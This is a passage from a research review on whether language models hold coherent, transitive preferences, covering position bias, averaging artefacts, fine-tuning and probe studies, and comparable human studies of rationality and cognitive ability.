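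Position bias can also make a model with a single ranking fail the strong test, even when the order of the options is held fixed. Suppose a model ranks the three gifts at equal intervals, favours whichever option it sees first, and always sees the ticket before the parrot and the parrot before the bicycle. It might pick the parrot over the bicycle 88 per cent of the time, the bicycle over the ticket 50 per cent, and the parrot over the ticket 73 per cent, which is too low for strong transitivity. Averaging over both orders gives 69, 69 and 84 per cent, which passes. Chawla and colleagues also rejected the null model for the averaged data, so a constant bias towards one position can't be the whole explanation.

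The study by Ford and colleagues does not assume equal noise. They averaged 15 numerical answers to each question and allowed the answers to some questions to vary more than others. They then tested whether any assignment of dollar values to flights, apartments and hotel rooms could reproduce the averages. They rejected that possibility in all nine groups of questions for five of their six models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen's answers about hotels were the furthest from fitting any single set of values, so it probably failed fewer tests because its answers were noisier. The failures came mostly from disagreement between asking by price and asking by swap. For 2 to 12.5 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers, an inconsistency that more repetitions would not remove.

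### Moral choices in one order at a time

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning off. The models judged which of two acts was morally worse, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech. Each act violated one of seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The acts were divided into six groups, from more to less severe, and each group appeared in two presentation orders. This gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all, each with 21 pairs.

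Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" instead of sampled choices. They found that 36 of the 60 sets passed the weak test, meaning that one ranking agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. Only 8 sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair, and 6 of those belonged to GPT-5.2. DeepSeek passed the weak test on 9 of its 12 sets but never met the 90 per cent standard, so it often had a ranking but followed it loosely. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture.

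The 36 passes out of 60 are far more than chance would produce, since only about one choice set in 400 would pass if the favoured answer on each pair were random. Most of the 24 failures were narrow. Seven principles make 35 groups of three, and 15 of the failing choice sets had a cycle in only one of those groups. Across all 60 choice sets, Wasson and colleagues list 39 cycles in 2,100 groups of three, or just under 2 per cent.

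However, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's choice sets, physical care fell from first place to sixth and the rest of the ranking nearly reversed. Position bias could explain these changes. If a fixed list determines which act comes first in each pair, a model that always answers "1" will appear to rank the acts in list order, and reversing every pair will reverse the ranking. Such a model would have no cycles in either order and would pass all three tests. Some of the 36 passes may therefore reflect position bias.

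### What averaging creates and conceals

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities across the 12 sets, four of the five models passed the weak test and fitted a mixture. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

This can happen because sets of frequencies that fit no mixture can average to a set that does, although an average of mixtures is always another mixture. Suppose that in one presentation order a model picks the parrot over the bicycle 90 per cent of the time, the bicycle over the ticket 90 per cent, and the parrot over the ticket 70 per cent. The earlier table shows that no mixture produces these frequencies. If position bias reverses them to 10, 10 and 30 per cent in the other order, no mixture fits those either. But the average is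 50 per cent for every pair, which fits a mixture perfectly.

Averaging sets of choices can make them more or less likely to pass the weak test. Wasson and colleagues give an example with frequencies of 90, 60 and 90 per cent in one set and 20, 90 and 0 per cent in another. Each set fits a single ranking, but they average to 55, 75 and 45 per cent, which is a cycle. The same thing happened with Llama 4. Most of its separate sets had no more than one cycle, but its averaged choices had 11 out of a possible 35, slightly more than random choices would produce.

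Wasson and colleagues call the averaged structure an artifact and write that it matched none of the separate choice sets, but in their table GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it produced in both presentation orders of the fourth group. The averages also combine different acts, and a model may reasonably rank authority higher when someone vandalises a courthouse than when a teenager comes home late. Rankings that differ between groups of acts are therefore less worrying than choices that change when the same pair is presented in the opposite order.

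### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues conclude that language models have several orderings, while Wasson and colleagues find that few choice sets fit a mixture and that one ranking usually explains the choices that are transitive. They disagree partly because they apply different standards. Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture predicts better than one ordering with equal noise, which it can do even if it is wrong. Wasson and colleagues require the mixture to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly. Few people would call a model incoherent if it picked the parrot over the bicycle and the bicycle over the ticket 99 per cent of the time, but the parrot over the ticket 97 per cent of the time, yet it would fail this second test.

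Chawla and colleagues also pooled answers across four wordings and two presentation orders before fitting their mixtures, and this averaging makes a mixture easier to fit. Some of the orderings they found may correspond to different wordings. They repeated the transitivity test for each wording and order, but didn't report refitting the mixtures that way. Their reasoning models wrote out steps before choosing, while all the answers in the other study were immediate. The studies also differed in their models and subjects.

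Neither explanation can account for the 47 sets that failed the mixture test, because one ranking with independent noise is a special case of a mixture, whatever the variances. Something specific to the pair must affect the choice, such as how easily the two acts can be compared or which one comes first.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used a design that could help separate random errors from changes of preference. Each person answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions, and he estimated a separate error rate for each person and question. If preferences stay fixed within a session and errors are independent, someone who makes errors 10 per cent of the time will contradict themselves on 18 per cent of the repeated questions. Answers that differ between sessions more often than that indicate a change of preference. Language models don't have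 sessions, but an experimenter could treat each combination of wording and order as one. Researchers who study people can also use response times to separate random errors from real cycles of preference.

### Whether size plays any part

Neither study is a controlled comparison of model sizes. Chawla and colleagues remark that Gemma 4 31B matches the main human ordering on the car dilemmas and the smaller Gemma 3 12B does not, but the two belong to different generations. The number of orderings shows no clear trend with size across their seven models. A trend would be hard to interpret anyway, because a model's single ordering may be uniformly uninformative, as they suspect for some models on half-lives. When wording and order were fixed, the smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, exceeded the expected shortfall from strong transitivity by more than any other model on all four tasks, but the largest,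 Qwen 3.6 35B, had the third-highest excess on the car dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies and didn't compare them by size.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) come closest to a proper comparison in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, some trained only to predict text and others trained further for conversation. The models chose between gambles taken from experiments on people, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. The study used five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities. In 600 tests of weak transitivity and mixtures, they found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11. Seven of these came from the conversational version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters,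 and none came from models trained only to predict text.

A model can easily pass these tests without having a ranking. Song and colleagues combined both presentation orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would split 10 to 10 on every pair. Only about 5 per cent of all possible patterns of choice frequencies fit a mixture, and an even split lies well inside that region. The analysis would therefore favour a mixture by nearly 20 to 1 over an unrestricted statistical model. The results for the text-prediction models consistently favoured the mixture, as we should expect if those models had answered by position or at random. A model fails only if it chooses firmly enough that P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) exceeds 1 by more than P(x ≻ z), so a weak model that hardly distinguishes the gambles may pass while a more decisive one fails.

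Model size seems to affect how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* that small models typically gave consistent answers to 50 to 85 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and that medium-sized models seemed much more consistent. The questions tested general and medical knowledge, but if small models' preferences varied as much, they would produce extra cycles.

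Mazeika and colleagues averaged both orders of each pair before fitting utilities, which makes it harder to tell how much of the reported trend has this cause. In the moral choices, GPT-5.2 passed the weak test on 10 of 12 sets and Gemini on 6, but after averaging both passed and had the same ranking, so a real difference between them was lost. For Llama 4, averaging produced many cycles that were absent from the separate sets. A trend based on averaged choices could therefore be too flat or too steep, depending on how position affects the smaller models. Counting majority cycles within each presentation order, as well as after averaging, would show which.

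## Easier tests, further training and readings of internal states

If a small model has a ranking that its answers reflect poorly, an experimenter should be able to bring it out by asking in an easier way or training the model briefly, and might find traces of it in the network's internal activity. Researchers have tried all three methods, but mostly on abilities other than preference.

### Easier questions

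A child can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability under study. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the word. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra demands of this kind cost small language models more than large ones. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text, on four tasks in two formats:

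| Task | Easier format | Harder format |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Trick questions | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability directly | Read its probability after a question about which word comes next |
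| Judging grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Answer "1" or "2" to a question about which is more correct |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

The models generally scored lower in the harder formats, and the smaller models' scores dropped the most. The link between model size and the drop was statistically significant on every task except the trick questions, where larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer. In the Pythia family, the drop hardly changed with size on most tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on the digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. Both abilities appeared earlier in training with the easier format.

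Guessing could explain part of this. A model that understands nothing about a digit pattern will sometimes favour the right answer on a list but will almost never write it, so it scores higher in the easier format without any hidden ability. This difference shrinks as models learn the task. The grammar task avoids the problem because guessing scores 50 per cent in both formats. But its link with size was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to 50 per cent in the harder format at every size. Word prediction gives the clearest support, though its easier format is exactly what the models were trained to do.

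None of these were preference tests. The usual preference question limits the model to two options, as the easier digit-pattern format did, but it also requires the model to answer a question about them with a label, as the harder grammar format did. The preference question probably imposes a demand that hurts small models' performance.

An easier preference test would start by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of sampling a letter, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios. The next step would be to remove the letters. An experimenter could give the model the text "I can have a parrot or a bicycle. I would rather have the" and compare the probabilities of "parrot" and "bicycle" as the next word. One word may simply be more common, so the experimenter would also need a neutral text, such as "The picture shows a parrot and a bicycle. On the left is the". The score for the parrot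 would then be

log P(parrot | choice text) − log P(parrot | neutral text).

Both texts have to name both options, because if the experimenter scored each option on its own, each would get a single number, and preferences ranked by those numbers can't form a cycle.

If the capacity is latent in small models, removing the letters should eliminate many cycles in the small models of a family and few in the large ones. But Hu and Frank could check answers against correct ones, whereas preferences have no correct answers. A model that always favoured the alphabetically earlier word would also have no cycles, so the experimenter would have to check that the model favours the same options in both formats.

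### How much training counts as teaching

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. Because fine-tuning changes the network, an improvement may mean that the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned weak models could predict what stronger ones would do without fine-tuning. They used copies of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at various points in training. With fine-tuning, accuracy started to climb in weaker models than it did without. They measured how far this starting point moved with different amounts of fine-tuning data, using only the 3-billion-parameter copies, and could then predict where the climb would begin without fine-tuning. On MMLU and GSM8K's mathematics problems, this worked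 for models trained with about four times as much computation, and on two other tests for about twice as much.

This would make sense if fine-tuning exposed abilities that had only begun to develop. However, the fine-tuned models also had a flat stretch at the bottom of the curve, so fine-tuning wasn't enough for the weakest copies. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that additional ordinary training would have caused.

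Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, say that training elicits a capability when it makes common an answer the model could already produce within a realistic budget, and creates one when the answer was previously out of reach. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. It will probably not give that answer in ten attempts, but it has about a 95 per cent chance of giving it at least once in 3,000. Whether training counts as elicitation or creation therefore depends partly on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

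This criterion is awkward to apply to forced choices, because a model can always produce either letter but may not be able to produce a coherent set of answers. Ten options make 45 pairs, and random answers to all 45 would fit a ranking only about once in ten million attempts. If we trained a model that guesses to be coherent, the training would count as elicitation if we judged each answer separately, and as creation if we judged the whole set. I think it should count as creation, because coherence is a property of the whole set.

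Another approach is to measure how much information the training had to supply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, record the model's error on each training example before it learns from that example. They then subtract its average error on new examples after training and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (error on example i before learning from it − final error on new examples).

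Error is measured in bits. A model that gives each of two letters a probability of 50 per cent has an error of 1 bit. Suppose training eventually reduces this to 0.1 bits, and we add up the error above that final level over all the training examples. If the error drops all at once after ten examples, the total is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If it falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples, the total is about 450 bits. The smaller total suggests that the model already had the ability. A single example may be enough if the model already has several methods and training only has to select the one the task requires.

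*Bits That Count* applies this measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent.

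There is no natural cut-off between a hidden ability and a new one, since a model can have part of an ability. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model the identifiers of medical terms more accurately when it already had some trace of them. Even heavy training does not always build an ability from scratch. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening mechanisms already in the network, and that it can also hide an ability in a way that simple changes reverse.

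Donoway and colleagues warn that a model learns the format of an answer quickly, which can look like elicitation, and they recommend scoring only the answer itself. In a forced choice, the whole answer is a letter, so learning to use letters is hard to separate from learning to choose coherently. One solution would be to train two copies of a small model, one on the ranking that its answers weakly favour and the other on a shuffled ranking of the same options. Both copies have to learn the format, so if the first needs much less information than the second, the model probably had some of that ranking beforehand.

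### Training small models to choose consistently

*Aligning with Logic* (2024) comes closest to training for coherence itself. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a set of comparisons that they had made larger and more consistent. On 200 test items, the model's comparisons became significantly more transitive and less dependent on order. But training on deliberately corrupted comparisons also made the model much more consistent, so some of the gain probably came from practice at the task. The comparisons were also judgments that the researchers could check against human ones, unlike preferences between a parrot and a bicycle.

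In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) tested smaller models on moral dilemmas, such as whether a teenager should tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. At first, Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters answered almost at random and often picked the first option. Agarwal and Choudhury then trained separate copies on 3,200 dilemmas each, with correct answers that always put honesty above justice, justice above autonomy, or autonomy above honesty. The copies chose correctly on more than 98 per cent of new dilemmas from the same source, and on more than 90 per cent of a small set written by people.

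A network with 1 billion parameters can therefore apply one priority consistently to unfamiliar stories. But the training doesn't seem to have uncovered an existing ranking. The three priorities form a cycle, so any ranking of the three values would contradict at least one of the priorities, yet the models learned all three about equally well. They may already have been able to recognise which option was honest, but the training supplied the priority.

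Agarwal and Choudhury also tested whether learned priorities combine. They took the change that training had made to a model's weights and removed the part associated with following the answer format. Subtracting the rest from the original model reversed the trained priority. For example, the change from a copy trained to put honesty above justice produced a model that put justice above honesty. They then combined the change for honesty over justice with the change for justice over autonomy. A transitive chooser with both priorities would put honesty above autonomy, but the combined model answered almost at random. The two changes were nearly at right angles, as unrelated changes would be. This is only indirect evidence about transitivity, because the changes came from separate copies. Training one copy on both priorities and then testing it on honesty against autonomy would be more informative.

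Mazeika and colleagues did train a model on preferences between outcomes. They simulated a citizen assembly, a group that represents the public, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to match its choices. Agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open questions, the share of answers that named the model's highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. These figures show that the new preferences extended beyond the training questions, but not whether they contained fewer cycles. Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a ranking, as with the student's meeting places, so a model that matched the assembly perfectly might still be incoherent.

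In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes training a model for coherence without giving it correct answers. A program would generate choice problems, calculate how badly the model's responses violate the axioms of rational choice, and use the result as a penalty in training. Andrews describes three penalties.

The first covers probabilities. Suppose a model gives both rain and no rain tomorrow a probability of 60 per cent. It should then pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one that returns $1 if it rains and one that returns $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of bets, which here is 10 cents, because the model loses 20 cents on two $1 tickets.

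The second covers spending. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests whether choices from budgets could come from maximising one utility function. Suppose a model has $10, apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and it buys four apples and two oranges. The prices then swap, and it buys two apples and four oranges. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost 80 per cent of the budget or more, so the consistency index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 already averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on this index in problems with two goods. Training would probably need harder problems to have much effect.

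The third penalty covers investments that pay different amounts in different states of the world. It is zero if one set of beliefs and one utility function, with diminishing or constant returns to money, could explain every choice.

Andrews reports no training experiment with these penalties. Such training might make a small model coherent by teaching it a trivial rule, since a model that spent its whole budget on apples every time would have a spending penalty of zero. To rule this out before drawing conclusions about latent capacity, an experimenter would have to compare the model's new ranking with the slight preferences it showed before training, and test it on options that the training didn't include.

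### Readable rankings

When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Mazeika and colleagues fed single outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" into each model and recorded the activations. They then fitted linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. For the mean, a linear probe has the form

μ(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the list of activations for outcome x. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every outcome, and the researchers fit them to the model's own choices. The probes predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models, and generally did better in deeper layers. As scale increased, their accuracy approached that of the ordinary utility fit.

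A probe gives each outcome a single number, so its ranking can't contain cycles, and the only evidence is how well it predicts choices. The ordinary fit can only estimate the utility of an outcome that appears in its training data, and the probes used the same data. The test choices were therefore probably new pairs of outcomes from the training data. A probe with more weights than there are outcomes can usually reproduce any list of utilities. A stricter test would withhold some outcomes from training, or compare the results with those of a probe trained on shuffled utilities.

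Even a probe that passed this test might find a ranking that the model doesn't use. To predict text well, a model has to represent the fact that people dread asteroid impacts and like kayaks. A probe could turn that information into a sensible ranking even if a bias toward answering "A" determined the model's choices. If the choices did agree with the probe's ranking, they might still be caused by something correlated with it, such as how positive the words sound.

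To check whether the model uses the probe's ranking, an experimenter could add a multiple of w to the activations for a bicycle while the model chooses between the bicycle and a concert ticket. If the model does use the ranking, it should choose the bicycle more often, and an equally large change in a random direction should have less effect. Mazeika and colleagues mention interventions on internal representations only as future work.

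Probes are less accurate in small models, as the emergent reading predicts, but noisy answers could also cause this. Suppose a small model follows a ranking on 60 per cent of its answers, and the experimenter records its majority choice from 20 answers to each question. A probe that recovered the ranking perfectly would match only about 81 per cent of the recorded choices, counting ties as half. A real probe would do worse, because it would have to learn the ranking from those choices. A small model might also encode value in a form that a linear formula can't recover, or work it out only when it is given two options together.

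However, the same noise affects the ordinary utility fit, and the probes fall further behind that fit in smaller models. Small models' choices apparently have some order that the probes don't find in the models' activations, which is the opposite of what the latent reading predicts. This favours the emergent reading only slightly, because noise may hurt the probes more than the ordinary fit.

Researchers could reduce the noise by training the probe on choices the same small model makes in reasoning mode, while still reading its activations without reasoning. If the probe then predicted reasoned choices between outcomes that were not in its training data, the network would contain much of the information behind those choices before it wrote anything.

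## Comparisons between people of different cognitive ability

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people long before researchers tested the preferences of language models. Someone who doesn't give the normative response may have slipped despite knowing how to reach it, or may lack the mental resources to work it out. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles in logic and probability. Fewer studies, mainly by economists, test whether a person's choices fit a single ranking, which is closer to what researchers measure in models.

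### What correlated errors imply

When someone gives an answer that an experimenter counts as a reasoning error, the person may have lapsed, lacked the capacity to answer correctly, or understood the question differently from the experimenter. The answer may also be right, and the experimenter may have applied the wrong norm. We can't tell which explanation is correct from an average score on one task, but differences between individuals can help.

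Suppose everyone has the right rules and fails only through passing lapses, such as a moment's distraction. A lapse on a logic puzzle doesn't make the same person more likely to lapse ten minutes later on a question about statistics, so errors on the two tasks should be uncorrelated. If people instead fail because they are short of memory or processing capacity, the same shortage affects them on both tasks. Their errors should then correlate across tasks and with scores on a test of general cognitive ability.

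Psychologists tested this on university students, about 180 in a first experiment and 530 in a second. In the syllogism task, the students judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises when logic conflicted with common knowledge. For example, "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. In the selection task, the students saw four cards marked A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that an A always has a 3 on its back. Few people choose the correct cards, A and 7, which are the only ones that could reveal an A without a 3. In a typical question from the statistical task, a large survey of car buyers conflicted with one friend's heartfelt advice.

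Correlations among these and similar tasks were about .25 to .40. The students' scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, predicted their performance on every task:

| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | .47 | .41 |
| Selection task | .39 | not used |
| Evaluating arguments without regard to one's own opinion | .36 | .37 |
| Statistical reasoning | .35 | .38 |
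| Judging whether two things vary together | not used | .24 |
| Testing one variable at a time | not used | .22 |
| Not judging a decision worse because a better outcome is easy to imagine | not used | .21 |
| Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | not used | .17 |
| All seven tasks of the second experiment combined | | .547 |

The combined score has the strongest correlation with the SAT because lapses on separate tasks partly cancel out. Even so, the two share only about 30 per cent of their variation.

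These results rule out the view that all errors are lapses that everyone is equally likely to make. Lapses may still explain the errors if some people are more prone to them than others. Suppose all the students know the right rules, but half of them lapse on 10 per cent of questions and the other half on 40 per cent. Their scores on two tasks of five questions each would correlate at about .41, even though every error was a random lapse. To tell careless students from limited ones, an experimenter would have to repeat the questions and see whether each student kept missing the same ones.

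The correlations with the SAT could also have other causes. Students who try hard on one test probably try hard on others, and able students may be better at guessing what the experimenter means by an ambiguous question.

The researchers warned against making too much of computational limitations. On every task, some students whose ability was below their university's average gave the normative response. Correlations of this size make that likely. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of .47 implies that about a third of the students with below-average SAT scores did better than average on the syllogisms. Most of the students who failed therefore probably had enough capacity to succeed. Measures of thinking style, such as willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs, accounted for some of the variation that ability left unexplained. Differences in capacity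 probably matter more outside universities, which admit few people of low ability.

### Biases that ability does not predict

In the same research, two well-known errors had almost no relation to ability. The false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions, was unrelated to SAT scores. Overconfidence, or being more certain of one's answers than their accuracy justifies, had a negligible correlation with ability.

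A zero correlation suggests that the normative response doesn't require much processing capacity. It may also mean that the experimenter has chosen the wrong norm. If a response is better, people who understand the problem well should give it more often than people who don't. If they don't give it more often, there is less reason to think it is the right answer. For false consensus, the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Stephen Hoch had already argued that the usual norm was too simple. A person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about what other people think, so it can be reasonable to use it.

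Later work found many more biases that cognitive ability does not predict. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many of the classic effects, including framing effects, anchoring on an irrelevant number and the sunk-cost effect, did not correlate with ability. In a further experiment, ability did predict who avoided some errors, such as letting belief override logic in syllogisms. Stanovich (2013) reports that myside bias, favouring one's own position when weighing arguments, has very little relation to intelligence.

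The design of the experiments explains some of this. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, many of these effects are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Half the participants might choose between a sure gain and a gamble, and the other half between the same outcomes described as losses. Nobody can then notice that the two versions are equivalent, so an able person has no contradiction to correct. Such an experiment can show that wording affects a group's choices, but not that any one person is incoherent.

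People may also have an ability and not think to use it. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of three questions that each suggest a quick wrong answer. One has the same form as the coat-and-chair question that Hu and Frank gave to language models. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the person must say how long it took to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

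The arithmetic is easy, yet in a sample of 346 people, most of them undergraduates, 56 per cent got all three questions wrong and fewer than 7 per cent got all three right. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated at .49 with a combined measure of syllogisms and 15 classic bias problems, compared with .41 for a short intelligence test. Cognitive Reflection scores still helped predict performance after the researchers allowed for intelligence, thinking style and working memory. They concluded that the test measures how readily people settle for the first answer that comes to mind. Intelligence tests miss this tendency because people taking them are told to do their best, whereas nothing in the lily-pad question suggests that it needs much thought.

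This is probably the best evidence in people for what would count as a latent capacity in a model. It isn't conclusive, because scores on the reflection test also correlate with intelligence, at about .40 in this sample. Two short subtests measure intelligence imperfectly, so controlling for them removes only part of its influence, and reflection test scores may still partly measure the rest.

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by using several tests of each ability and analysing only what the tests had in common, which removes most of the measurement error. They gave 331 people two tests of whether they ignore background frequencies, one test of whether they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and the selection task. Only some of these tests drew on a common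 ability, which correlated at .54 with general intelligence.

They also measured attention control, the ability to keep one's mind on a goal and suppress automatic responses. It correlated at .49 with the common reasoning ability and fully accounted for the link between that ability and working memory. This makes lapses harder to distinguish from limitations, because poor attention control is a lasting weakness that may cause repeated, temporary lapses like those of the careless students in the calculation above.

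### Choices from budgets

These puzzles don't measure what people prefer. To test whether choices fit a single ranking, economists use the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), described earlier with baskets of apples and oranges. In the best-known study of the general population, people chose between amounts of money instead of fruit.

Suppose a person divides points between a red account and a blue one, and a coin toss then decides which account pays out. The first budget allows up to 100 red points, up to 50 blue ones, or a mixture in which each blue point replaces two red ones. The person picks 30 red and 35 blue. The second budget swaps the two limits, and the person picks 40 red and 20 blue.

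As with the apples and oranges, the person could have afforded each choice when making the other. The bundle (40, 20) would have cost 80 per cent of the first budget, and (30, 35) would have cost 95 per cent of the second, so no single ranking allows both choices. GARP applies this test to every pair of choices and to longer chains, in which the person chooses one bundle over a second, the second over a third, and so on. The usual consistency score is the fraction of the budgets that remains after we shrink them just enough to remove every contradiction. Here it is 0.95, because below that level (30, 35) is no longer affordable on the second budget, which removes one of the two conflicting comparisons. A person with no contradictions scores 1.

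In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 25 such budgets to 1,182 adults from a panel chosen to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Scores were 2.6 percentage points lower among people with less education than among those with more, 3.3 points lower among people on low incomes than among those on high incomes, and 5.1 points lower among older people than among the young. The education gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so consistency varies far more within educational groups than between them.

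Choi and colleagues also found that more consistent people were wealthier. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, a consistency score one standard deviation higher for the person who handled the finances was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or past income. They interpret this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. But the result is a correlation, so an unmeasured factor could cause both consistency and wealth.

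The direct link with cognitive ability is weaker than one might expect from the argument about wealth. Among the 467 participants who also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, test scores and consistency scores had a correlation of only .193, which means the two measures share less than 4 per cent of their variation.

### Children, students and economists

If consistent choice depended heavily on reasoning ability, it should improve steeply during childhood. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry offered 11 lists of snacks to 31 second-graders (aged about 7), 42 sixth-graders (aged about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each list had three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, such as three bags and two boxes. Participants circled their favourite combination on every list and received their choice from one list. This test was simpler than the Dutch one because participants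 had no budgets to calculate.

| Group | Average number of choices that violate GARP | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 4.3 | 26% |
| Age 11 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 2% |

The simulated random choices were drawn from the options participants had picked, in the same proportions. Even the 7-year-olds were much more consistent than this simulation. Consistency improved up to age 11 but hardly at all afterwards, even though the undergraduates were both older and a more select group. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might show a larger improvement.

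They also had mathematics scores for 37 of the 11-year-olds. Pupils with higher scores made slightly fewer inconsistent choices, but the relation, equivalent to a correlation of about −.12, was not statistically significant. With so few pupils, only a correlation beyond about .32 in either direction would have been significant. The result is therefore compatible with no relation and with one as strong as many in the table of reasoning tasks.

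Knowledge of the test can also produce consistency. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on graduate students and teachers of economics. Most of them took as much as possible of one snack every time, and later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP and wanted to avoid embarrassment. Their high scores reflected their understanding of the theory and had little to do with what they wanted to eat.

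### Switching back and forth

Other experiments test consistency by offering a series of increasingly attractive alternatives. A child might choose between five tokens today and a larger number in four weeks, with the larger number rising from one question to the next. A consistent child switches from the immediate tokens to the delayed ones at most once. Suppose a child waits for six tokens but takes the five immediate tokens when the alternative is seven in four weeks. If the child prefers seven later to six later, as nearly everyone would, these preferences form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues applied the same logic when they gave language models ladders of improving outcomes.

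Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, analysed such choices by 686 Danish children, most of them between 9 and 16, and 2,332 adults. Everyone took a form of the Cognitive Reflection Test and a visual pattern-completion test, which measures the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. About 20 per cent of the children switched more than once when choosing between dates, and 24 per cent did when choosing between a lottery and safer options. Among the adults, who chose only between gambles, 15 per cent switched more than once.

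People who scored higher on either test made fewer inconsistent choices. An adult who scored one standard deviation higher on both was about 8 percentage points less likely to switch back and forth, a difference equal to roughly half the average rate. But a test score is a poor guide to which individuals will be inconsistent, because even most people with low scores chose consistently. Adding both tests to age and sex raised the share of variation explained only from 2.8 to 5.8 per cent.

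Adults who were inconsistent in one wave of the study were more likely to be inconsistent in another, and to have misunderstood the payoffs in a separate game. Some people are evidently prone to inconsistency over the long term, though the study can't distinguish those who found the questions hard from those who paid little attention.

Errors can also look like preferences. Willadsen and colleagues describe earlier work on the same adults, which showed that the apparent link between ability and caution depends on how experimenters arrange the list of choices. People who answer carelessly tend to switch later than someone who cares only about average winnings if that person would switch near the top of the list, which makes them appear afraid of risk, and earlier if that person would switch near the bottom, which makes them appear to like gambling.

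### How stable consistency scores are

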